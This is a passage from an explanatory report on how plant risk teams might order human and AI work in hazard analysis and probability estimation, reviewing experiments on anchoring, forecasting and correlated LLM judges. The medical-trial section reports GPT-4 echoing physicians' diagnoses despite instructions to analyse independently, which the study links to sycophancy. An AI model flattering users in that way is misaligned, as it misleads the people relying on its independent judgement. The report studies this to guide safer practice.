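In the model, each effect leaves a reviewer with a fraction of their usual ability to find what the AI missed: 0.8 for framing, 0.3 for attention, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for time pressure. Multiplied together, these leave only about 0.10 of that ability, and attention causes the largest reduction.

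In the model, "quality" is the share of all safety-critical issues that the analysis identifies, which is close to scenario coverage. A person working alone finds h = 0.85 of the issues, and the AI finds a = 0.65. In the table, s is the 0.10 that a reviewer keeps, and k is the number of people.

| Order | Formula | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first, one reviewer | a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − s × h)^k] | 0.68 |
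| Separate, three people and the AI | 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × (1 − h)^k × (1 − a) | 0.88 |
| Clerical AI, one person | h × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) | 0.84 |
| People-first, one person | h + (1 − h) × 0.7 × 0.7 × a | 0.90 |

With one reviewer, the AI-first formula is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85. The AI finds 65%, and the reviewer finds 8.5% of the rest.

In the separate order, 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of issues fall into a blind spot that the people and the AI share. The team misses any other issue only if all three people and the AI miss it. The clerical formula includes a 3% chance that the AI's paperwork contains some safety reasoning, which would affect half of the issues. In the people-first order, the AI looks for the 15% of issues that the person missed. The person's draft steers the AI, which reduces its ability to find them by 30%, and the person then accepts 70% of its correct suggestions.

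### Problems with the model

Siddique says these parameters are illustrative and calls for experiments to measure them, but the main warning doesn't depend on their exact values. If the AI finds 65% of the issues, a single reviewer would have to keep about two thirds of their unaided ability for the AI-first order to match one person working alone. The model assumes reviewers keep a tenth, so the AI-first order would still come out worse even if they kept several times that much.

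Other numbers in the paper are less reliable. According to the text, AI-first stops being harmful once the AI finds 74% of the issues, but the paper's own formula, h(1 − s)/(1 − s × h), gives a threshold of about 84%. An AI that finds 74% would give a quality of about 0.76, well below the baseline of 0.85. A plant that used 74% as its pass mark would therefore approve a process that the model predicts will miss more hazards than one engineer working alone.

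The 0.88 for separate work also makes AI look more useful than it is, because it comes from three people and an AI, while the baseline is one person. Under the same assumptions, three people without AI reach 0.878 and adding the AI raises this to 0.879, so nearly all of the gain comes from the two extra people. A fair comparison would also have three people review the draft in the AI-first approach, which gives about 0.73. Separate work is still clearly better, but including the AI in it makes almost no difference in this model.

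Only the formula for the separate order includes a penalty for shared blind spots, and this produces odd results. For one person and the AI, it gives 0.84, slightly less than the person finds alone, although merging two lists can't remove anything from either. Even with a perfect AI, the merged analysis would reach only 0.88. If 12% of issues are invisible to both people and the AI, no order can exceed 0.88, so the 0.90 for people-first is impossible. The AI-first formula also treats the three reviewers' misses as independent, though all three have just read the same draft.

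Time pressure matters even more. According to the text, it also affects separate work and the person's first draft in the people-first order, but only the AI-first formula includes it. If the manager cuts the drafting time by the same 40%, the person finds 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 of the issues alone, and the people-first result falls from 0.90 to 0.67, slightly worse than AI-first. A cut of 15%, which Siddique considers typical for separate work, would still lower it to 0.81. The advantage of people-first in the model therefore depends on the manager leaving people enough time to write a proper draft.

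The next table shows what the formulas predict for better AIs, with everything else unchanged.

| Share of issues the AI finds | AI-first | Separate | Clerical AI | People-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

AI-first overtakes separate work when the AI finds about 87% of the issues, and it overtakes people-first when the AI finds about 91%. Siddique's claim that the working order matters and the AI's capability doesn't is therefore too strong, even within the model. Part of the reversal comes from the model's assumption that reviewers keep every correct item in an AI's draft but reject 30% of the correct suggestions the same AI makes after they have written their own draft.

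A team can't tell where it falls in this table, since nobody has the complete list of hazards. The formulas also ignore false alarms, although most of the HAZOP scenarios that Lee and colleagues examined were invalid. At the bottom of the AI-first column, nearly everything the team finds comes from the AI. The 5% of hazards still missed would be much the same at every plant that used the same model, so a whole industry could have identical gaps even if its teams found a high share of hazards on average.

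### Experiments with teams

Natali, Marconi and colleagues tested whether it matters if people or the AI go first in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, using 46 master's students and 19 logic puzzles. Some students worked alone with an AI and others in groups of four. The AI was a mock-up with scripted answers, right on 13 puzzles and wrong on six. Its first nine answers were all correct so that the students would learn to trust it.

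Everyone first had 60 seconds to answer each puzzle privately. The AI-first groups then saw the AI's answer and had 120 seconds to discuss it. The group-first groups talked for 60 seconds and agreed on an answer, then saw the AI's and had another 60 seconds to reconsider.

| Who answered | Before group discussion or AI | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first groups | 57.9% | 78.9% |
| Group-first groups | 50.0% | 75.0% |
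| Individuals with AI | not comparable | 69.1% |
| AI alone | not applicable | 68.4% |

The two kinds of group finished less than one puzzle apart out of 19, and the AI-first groups had started ahead. Group-first groups followed the AI's wrong answers less often but also rejected more of its right ones. Natali and colleagues suspect that agreeing on an answer first can entrench groupthink and lead a group to dismiss the AI's advice. This is plausible, since four people who have just agreed on an answer have a reason to defend it. But the group-first groups also had only half as long to consider the advice, which could explain the same result.

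The experiment is too small to show which of these explanations is right. The article reports six groups, but its test statistics are consistent with seven, three AI-first and four group-first. If one AI-first group had got two more puzzles wrong, the gap would have nearly disappeared. Neither kind of group did significantly better than the AI alone. It is also easier to accept a correct answer to a logic puzzle once somebody explains it than to recognize that a hazard list is incomplete.

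A much larger experiment points towards using AI early, though for a different kind of work. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 148 teams of three students to design products that combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. They spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes on a final review. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to different periods of access to the LLM DeepSeek V3.2. Four industry and design experts, who didn't know which teams had used it, rated the proposals.

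| Access to AI | Expert rating (1 to 7) | Written ideas after the search stage | Proposals submitted | Submitted text that matched material from the search stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.39 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 22% |
| During search | 4.88 | 19.8 | 2.9 | 71% |
| During selection | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5% |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 32% |

Early access to the AI produced significantly better proposals than late access. In Huang and colleagues' explanation, ideas that arrive before a team makes its choice have to compete with one another, so a larger pool gives the team better ones to pick from. Teams tend to add later ideas without comparing them, because little time remains. Teams that first got the AI during selection used 29% of their queries to ask for new ideas, though they were told to choose among existing ones. Teams with access throughout used 11% of their selection-stage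 queries this way.

The plant shouldn't necessarily let the AI go first. With early access, the number of ideas that team members wrote down themselves fell from 3.9 to 1.3 per team. The AI's extra ideas may make up for that when a team is developing a product, but a risk team could lose the operator's remark about the silenced alarm, which 18 more ideas from the AI wouldn't replace. However, the count covers only written drafts, so the students may have shared more of their own ideas in conversation.

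The late-access teams also show a risk of having people go first. They kept only 11% of the ideas they had written before they got access to the AI, compared with 32% for teams without AI. In addition, 9.6% of the AI's ideas went into their final documents without the other members seeing them, compared with 3.9% under early access. In a risk analysis, such an idea might be a safeguard that nobody at the plant has discussed. A team that uses the AI to look for gaps should therefore do so while the list is still open, and should compare the AI's suggestions with everything else before choosing which scenarios to analyse.

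An experiment with individuals supports writing first within the search stage. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments supporting a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write three ideas of their own first. The second group's ideas were significantly less similar to GPT-4's (0.65 against 0.90 on the researchers' scale). This group also listed more ideas (5.6 against 3.9 on average), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and people who start using the AI with three ideas already written tend to finish with more anyway. The ideas within each person's list were about equally varied in both groups.

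Huang and colleagues point out that the two experiments don't conflict, because both timings come before any selection. Using AI early gives a team more to choose from, and a short period of independent writing keeps people's ideas from following the AI's. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes a study by Gürkan and Yan, whose chatbot gave teams extra facts for a decision. The chatbot improved information sharing and decisions most when it provided the facts early in the discussion.

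### Experiments in medicine

Researchers have tested the order in which people and AI give their judgements more carefully with doctors, whose judgements other doctors can check, than with engineers. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw an image-recognition AI's predictions together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the predictions and could then revise it.

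Radiologists who saw the AI's answer from the start were more likely to follow it, reporting 71% of the findings it flagged, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On the findings that radiologists dispute least, those who saw the answer from the start were more accurate than the other group when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Overall the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 91% and 90%, and the AI alone reached 94%.

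People who judged first hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements, or 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. This kept their judgements independent, but the AI was more accurate than they were. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a similar trade-off in earlier studies, where judging first protected people from bad advice but led experts to make less use of good advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) concludes from a reanalysis of an experiment on predicting risks that judging first does not necessarily teach people to tell good advice from bad.

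The most relevant result for groupthink may be that radiologists who saw the AI first agreed with one another more than those who judged first. Their agreement scores were 0.55 and 0.49, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The radiologists had never discussed the X-rays, so a team leader who received reports from the AI-first group might take the extra agreement as independent confirmation, when part of it came from the AI. However, seeing the AI first made little difference to how often radiologists reported flagged findings that were critical for the animal (67% against 65%), perhaps because they looked at these more carefully.

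LLMs complicate the choice further because they can also read the person's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians written cases based on real patients. One group read a customized GPT-4's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using the usual reference works, and then consulted GPT-4, which compared their analysis with its own and criticized both. Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%.

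The three-point difference between the orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. However, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which was significant. The trial also allows a rough check of Siddique's model, whose formulas would predict scores of 0.88 for AI-first and 0.86 for people-first. The actual scores were 0.85 and 0.82, so the predicted order is right but both predictions are too high. The AI-first physicians also scored below the AI itself, which can't happen in the model because its reviewers never discard a correct item. A score for a diagnosis isn't a share of hazards found, so the resemblance is weak evidence, but it does suggest that a strong AI can make AI-first working look good, as the model predicts.

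When the physicians went first, GPT-4 often repeated their diagnoses, even though Everett and colleagues had explicitly told it to analyse the case before considering the physician's view. The researchers checked a sample of cases to see whether all three of a physician's initial diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis. All three appeared in 48% of cases when GPT-4 had seen the physician's answer, and in 3% when it hadn't. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the preprint of the trial, connects this with sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.

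This is a serious weakness of having people go first. If the process engineer pastes in a list of hose failures and asks what is missing, the LLM may return more hose failures and praise the list. The engineer will probably feel more confident, even though the LLM's answer was partly based on their own list. Siddique's formula allows for this effect with the assumed 30% loss. The trial shows that the effect exists, but its overlap figures don't measure how many useful suggestions the AI failed to make.

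People don't always defer to an AI that goes first. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked mammograms that another radiologist or an AI had already marked. Their final accuracy was 80.8% after the AI and 85.0% after a colleague, mainly because this AI raised more false alarms. But when the first readings were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI. Telling the radiologists whether a colleague or the AI had read first raised their rate of corrections from 13.6% to 19.1%.

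This counts against the idea that an AI's draft always weakens review, and it suggests that labelling AI-written items is an easy safeguard for teams. However, the extra corrections came mostly from removing the AI's false alarms. A box around healthy tissue prompts reviewers to check it, but they get no such prompt when the AI misses a tumour. A scenario missing from a hazard analysis is similar to the missed tumour, so Siddique's worry about attention still seems reasonable there.

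### An order for the tank analysis

None of these experiments used a real hazard analysis, so the best order for one is still a matter of judgement. A sensible choice for the plant is to have people and the AI work separately at first, even though the AI's separate work adds almost nothing in Siddique's formula. The formula sets the shared blind spot at 12% whether or not the AI takes part, so it can't account for the AI finding something that all the people overlooked.

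The five team members could each list scenarios while the manager gives an LLM the plant diagram and the unloading procedure in a fresh chat, without anyone's list. This keeps the team from anchoring on the AI's answer and the AI from echoing theirs. The manager then merges all the lists before the team drops any scenario, and marks which items came from the AI. A team member has to explain each AI item to the others, so that none enters the analysis unexamined. The manager can then give the AI the merged list and ask it to look for gaps, but its agreement with the list is very weak evidence that nothing is missing.

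The timing needs as much care as the order. Natali's group-first teams had a minute to reconsider a decision they had just made, and in the model, the advantage of having people go first disappears if they rush the first draft. If the plant can spare only one hour of staff time before the meeting, the operator and the maintenance planner should spend it writing down how the alarm, the valve and the night shift actually work, while the AI can cover the standard failures of hoses and pumps.

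## Estimating probabilities after seeing the AI's answer

Once the team has listed the scenarios, it has to estimate their probabilities. Suppose the manager wants to know how often the night shift has silenced the tank's high-level alarm when a delivery arrives. The process engineer guesses 2% of deliveries, the maintenance planner 6% and the shift operator 13%. The true figure, which can be calculated from the alarm log, is 8%. The three guesses average 7%, which is closer to the true figure than any single guess.

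Now suppose all three ask an LLM before they hand in their numbers. It suggests 5%, and each of them moves halfway towards it. The guesses become 3.5%, 5.5% and 9%, and their average falls to 6%. The engineer and the operator are closer to the truth, but the team's average is now two percentage points off instead of one.

### How better guesses can make a worse average

Researchers use the weight of advice to measure how far a person moves:

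weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The engineer went from 2 to 3.5 when the advice was 5, so the weight of advice is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it completely gives a weight of 1. Many other measures of reliance only record whether a person accepted or rejected an answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that weight of advice also works for numerical estimates. *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) notes that people typically move only about a third of the way toward a human adviser's estimate, even when moving halfway would be more accurate.

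The team's loss follows from an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − spread

Here the spread is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. The table applies the identity to the alarm, including a case where the LLM happens to give the true figure.

| | Estimates (%) | Average individual squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
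|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2, 6, 13 | 21.67 | 20.67 | 1.00 |
| Halfway to an AI's 5 | 3.5, 5.5, 9 | 9.17 | 5.17 | 4.00 |
| Halfway to an AI's 8 | 5, 7, 10.5 | 5.42 | 5.17 | 0.25 |

When everyone moves their estimate halfway to the AI's answer, the variance of the estimates falls to a quarter of its old value, whatever that answer is. Individual estimates look better because the extreme ones become less extreme. But averaging the team's estimates already let the operator's high guess offset the engineer's low one, so the average improves only if the AI pulls it toward the true probability.

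If everyone uses the same weight w, the new average is (1 − w) times the old one plus w times the AI's answer. The team's estimate therefore improves if the AI's answer is on the same side of the old average as the truth and doesn't overshoot the truth by more than (2 − w)/w times the team's original error. With a weight of one half, that limit is three times the error, so any answer between 7% and 11% would have helped this team. The average individual error would have fallen for any answer between about 1% and 17%. For most of that range, the members would have become more accurate on average while their combined estimate got worse.

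This can happen even when everyone acts sensibly. The AI's 5% was closer to the truth than two of the three guesses, so those two people were right to follow it. If errors are independent and don't lean in one direction, the best weight to give the AI is the person's typical squared error divided by the sum of the person's and the AI's typical squared errors. With errors like those in the example (21.7 for a person and 9 for the AI), each person should move about 70% of the way to the AI's answer. But the average of three independent guesses has only a third of the squared error of a single guess, so it should move only about 45% of the way. If each member moves 70%, the team's average does too, which gives the AI too much weight.

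The result changes if the members all started out wrong in the same direction. Had they guessed 2%, 3% and 4%, their average of 3% would have been five points off, and moving halfway to the AI's 5% would have cut the error to four points. An AI's estimate can help a team with a shared blind spot, provided the AI doesn't share it. The result also depends on who moves. If the operator, who has seen the night shift at work, had stayed at 13% while the other two moved halfway, the average would have been 7.3%, slightly better than without AI.

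### Experiments with AI-assisted forecasters

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, including the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, tested whether an AI's advice worsens a crowd's forecast (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). They asked people online to forecast six numbers, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that December. After exclusions, 991 participants remained.

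Every participant could chat with an AI assistant. One group got GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Another got the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group got a much weaker model instructed not to forecast.

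People who used the careful GPT-4-Turbo assistant had errors 24% lower than the control group. Oddly, those who used the overconfident one had errors 28% lower, though the difference between the two assistants was not significant. When the researchers asked both assistants directly, the careful one was closer to the truth on all six questions. On the question about refugees, its forecast was 20% too high, while the overconfident assistant's was 471% too high.

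Much of this comes from one question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price. Users of the overconfident assistant gave far higher estimates, which happened to be closer to the truth. The next table shows the errors with and without that question, scaled so that the questions are comparable.

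| | Control | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Group median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group median, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The researchers had predicted that the assistants would pull people towards the same numbers and so make the group's median (its middle forecast) less accurate. They found no such harm when all six questions were included. Without the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant still made individuals more accurate but nearly doubled the error of the group's median. This matches the pattern in the alarm example, and it did not appear with the good assistant.

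Schoenegger and colleagues are largely undecided about the effect on groups, which is reasonable because they dropped the Bitcoin question only after seeing the data. They also tested the accuracy of the median forecasts but didn't directly measure how similar the forecasts had become. The control group had an AI too, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done without one.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that the experiment does not establish what caused the gain. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder. Another possible explanation is that participants could type any number, so almost any suggestion of roughly the right size would have prevented the worst guesses. If so, a team has less to gain when it estimates something it knows well, such as its own alarm.

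A small pilot studied groups more like risk teams. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, put 78 people into teams of three and gave 14 of the 26 teams an LLM. The teams forecast economic and political events that people were betting real money on at Polymarket, a prediction market. Team members talked to one another, but each entered their own probability.

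Ming graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the usual measure for probabilities. It is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Ming multiplied the scores by 100.

| Forecasters | Brier score × 100 |
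|---|---|
| People in teams without AI (35) | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer (24) | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they already had (9) | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI (9) | 3.8 |
| The four AI models alone, on average | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's prices | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI scored about 13.6 on average, hardly better than those without it, but their scores varied widely. Those who used the AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Ming's notes suggest that the AI helped them firm up their reasoning without challenging it. This fits the trial with physicians in which GPT-4 tended to repeat the diagnosis it had just read.

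The pilot can't show that back-and-forth reasoning caused the good scores. Ming sorted people into styles after watching them work, and the nine best had scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility before they started. Members of a team also heard the same discussion, so the 77 forecasters provide less evidence than 77 people working separately would. In a separate pool of 30 people, Ming tried an LLM that asked questions and withheld answers. The share of people who reasoned with it rose from 21% to 30%, but users hated it, rating it 1 or 2 out of 10.

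A team can also count an AI's estimate as one more vote. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts, which found that mixed groups of 2 to 16 people and LLMs outperformed groups of only people or only LLMs. The LLMs were individually more accurate, and the people were more varied.

In the alarm example, averaging the three original guesses with the AI's 5% as a fourth gives 6.5%. This is worse than the original average of 7%, but better than the 6% that results when everyone moves halfway toward the AI's answer. The AI has a quarter of the weight as a fourth guess, but half if everyone moves halfway, regardless of the team's size.

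### How good AI forecasters have become

How much weight to give an AI's answer depends on its accuracy, which has improved a great deal since 2023. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that by October 2025, LLMs were forecasting better than the median member of the public on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better).

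In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, the organization behind the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The best system came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and the institute claims only that parity is likely.

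ForecastBench gives equal weight to two kinds of questions. Software generates the "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The "market" questions come from forecasting platforms. One example, from the institute's earlier post *How well can large language models predict the future?*, is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions too, which the institute considered significant because these questions often call for judgement about one-off events.

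Good Judgment objected within days in *Not So Fast*. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its points are strong. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update, while the AI systems kept improving. Superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts, and earlier research found that teams of them beat individuals. The institute had already listed the age of the baseline among its caveats and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

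Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The company cites a test by the *Financial Times* in which an AI system predicted US interest rate decisions about as well as the market, while relying heavily on market-based trackers.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this suspicion on 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the price. On an index where higher is better and answering 50% every time scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with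 it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

But the superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. Copying the prices is therefore a poor reason to rank the superforecasters above Cassi's system, which scored 76.6 on the same index to their 75.6. The copying is a stronger reason to doubt that ForecastBench results apply to a solvent tank, because an LLM at the plant has no such price to start from. There is no betting market on whether the night shift will silence an alarm.

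Live contests avoid the problem of the old baseline. In spring 2025, AI bots trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in a contest on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. In its next contest against professionals, in early 2026, ten professionals and the ten best bots forecast the same 99 questions, with the professionals' forecasts hidden from the bots. The bots trailed by 1.25 points, a gap that could be due to chance. In the summer 2026 contest, the gap shrank to 0.26 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). These results no longer support Good Judgment's July statement that the professionals were leading by a large margin.

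The professionals still do better as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. But it would now be hard to argue that the best AI systems are clearly worse than the best people at forecasting public events over a few months. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes changing their mind on this within a year. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, believes that people often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can look up the base rates for almost every part of a question. De Neufville also finds that AI systems are sometimes too confident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

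These systems differ from a chatbot that a plant manager might type a question into. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models.

Brier scores are also a weak measure of how well a forecaster estimates the chances of rare accidents. Suppose the tank has a 5% chance of overflowing in a given year, and an AI estimates 0.5%. On average, the mistake adds only (0.05 − 0.005)² = 0.002 to the AI's Brier score, a tenth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. The mistake would barely show on a leaderboard, but a team that relied on the estimate would underestimate the plant's expected losses from overflows tenfold.

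### Why a better AI can cause bigger mistakes

If an AI forecasts better than a team's members, they should give its answer more weight, which will reduce their errors on average. But the more weight they give it, the less their own knowledge affects the estimate when the AI is wrong.

In a hypothetical example, a team uses one of two AIs, each exactly right most of the time and ten points off when it fails. Without help, the team is three points off on the questions the AI gets right, but knows the correct answers to those the AI gets wrong, perhaps because they concern the night shift. The older AI fails on one question in five, so people move their estimates a third of the way towards its answer. The newer one fails on one in fifty, and people have learned to move nine tenths of the way.

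| | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Team's error when the AI is right | 2.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Team's error when the AI fails | 3.3 points | 9.0 points |
| Team's average error | 2.3 points | 0.5 points |

The newer AI is much better on average. Its failures are so rare that their errors add up to less than the older AI's. But the harm from an error isn't always proportional to its size. If the plant's safeguards can absorb an error of five points, the older AI never causes an accident, while the newer one causes a dangerous mistake on two questions in every hundred. The team is also less likely to notice those two mistakes after seeing dozens of correct answers in a row.

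The same failure may also affect many teams at once. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of social influence, a single authoritative source that many forecasters consult privately. Asking a second model is only a partial check, because different models make correlated errors.

The example doesn't justify ignoring a good AI, because it assumes that people know the answer whenever the AI doesn't. If they don't, deferring to the AI adds no errors. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where they think a human partner could make a difference to a computer's play between 1994 and 2004, but not afterwards. If forecasting follows the same course, people's guesses about interest rates will eventually add nothing to the AI's.

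This may take longer to happen with questions that depend on local knowledge, so a sensible team would vary the weight it gives the AI's estimate from one question to the next. It could largely accept the AI's figure for how often a certain type of hose bursts, since the AI may know of thousands of cases, and mostly keep its own figure for the silenced alarm.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

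So far, every team member has started with a guess. In practice, the planner may have no idea how often the night shift silences the alarm, and it would be useful for the manager to know that. If the planner says "I don't know", someone might check the alarm log.

In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues published five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, on whether access to AI changes people's willingness to admit ignorance. They asked everyone the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could always decline to answer.

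The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. Few people write about such details online, so a model trained mostly on text has little information about them and tends to make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost never got one right. If the AI had been reliable, following it would have been sensible, and a drop in "I don't know" answers might only have meant that people had learned the answer. Stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly, though GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest one, about a character's vehicle.

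In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could ask for an AI's answer declined 3%. Three later experiments also tracked correct answers. With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

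The fall in accuracy shows that some people gave up an answer that they knew or could have worked out. If the AI had only tempted people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped, the number of correct answers would have stayed the same. With a human adviser, people usually move only a third of the way towards the adviser's answer. One possible reason for the difference is that nobody had to write down their own answer before asking the AI. The veterinary radiologists who recorded their diagnosis first very rarely changed it.

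Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, they asked the AI less often and got more answers right. In one of these experiments, accuracy with AI rose from 11% to 16%, and the share of questions people declined rose from 2% to 8%. People who had the same incentives but no AI declined 41%. Whether people had to request the AI's answer or saw it automatically made little difference. When they saw it automatically and had no money at stake, they declined only 1% of the questions.

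Such small payments may be a poor guide to how an engineer behaves when lives are at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one kind of question and only an AI that was nearly always wrong. With an AI that is usually right, people might have even less reason to admit ignorance, but they would also lose less by guessing. The experiments are evidence of how people behave when an AI fails, not an estimate of how much harm AI does overall.

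For a risk team, these guesses also distort the average. Suppose the plant manager and the safety officer have no idea about the alarm and would have left the line blank. The average of the other three guesses is 7%. If the two of them instead ask the LLM and write down its 5%, the average of all five falls to 6.2%, and the AI's estimate is counted twice under other people's names. The sheet now shows five estimates, three of them between 5% and 6%, which looks like an emerging consensus.

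The plant can avoid most of this by having the members and the LLM work separately at first, as with the scenarios. The form needs a "don't know" option for each member and a separate line for the AI's estimate and the base rate behind it. Members may revise their estimates afterwards, but their first estimates stay on the form so that the team can calculate each person's weight of advice and see how much of any agreement came from the AI. If most members answer "don't know", somebody should read the alarm log.

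## Asking several AI models instead of one

The plant manager wants to know how often shut-off valves like the tank's fail to close. One LLM gives a figure of 2%. The manager doesn't quite trust it, so he or she asks two more LLMs from different companies and gets 2% and 3%. Those answers would be fairly good evidence if they came from three engineers who had never met. But the LLMs learned from much the same books and websites, and if many of those sources repeat an optimistic figure from a manufacturer's brochure, all three models may repeat it too.

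### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Averaging the estimates of n independent judges divides the variance of the error by n. If the judges' errors are correlated, averaging divides it by a smaller number, the effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the error correlation between any two judges. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. For three models with r = 0.77, the formula gives 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2. For three people with r = 0.2, it gives 3 / 1.4, or about 2.1.

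| Judges asked | Effective number, r = 0.2 | Effective number, r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 1.3 |

The effective number of judges can't exceed 1/r, however many a team adds. This formula is exact only if all judges make errors of the same typical size, according to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026).

Researchers have mostly applied the formula to panels of LLMs that grade or classify texts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine models from seven families of related models. The panel was equivalent to about two independent judges and did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any dataset. In *RoPoLL* (2026), scores from 13 LLM judges had an average correlation of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. With those values for r, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only about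 2.0 independent judges on the first two datasets and 1.4 on the third.

A panel of models can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, that checked product labels for online shops. Their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed each individual judge. The error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Giving a model different personas can widen the range of ideas it produces, but rewording a question seems to be a poor way to get a second judgement.

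### What a correlation of 0.77 means

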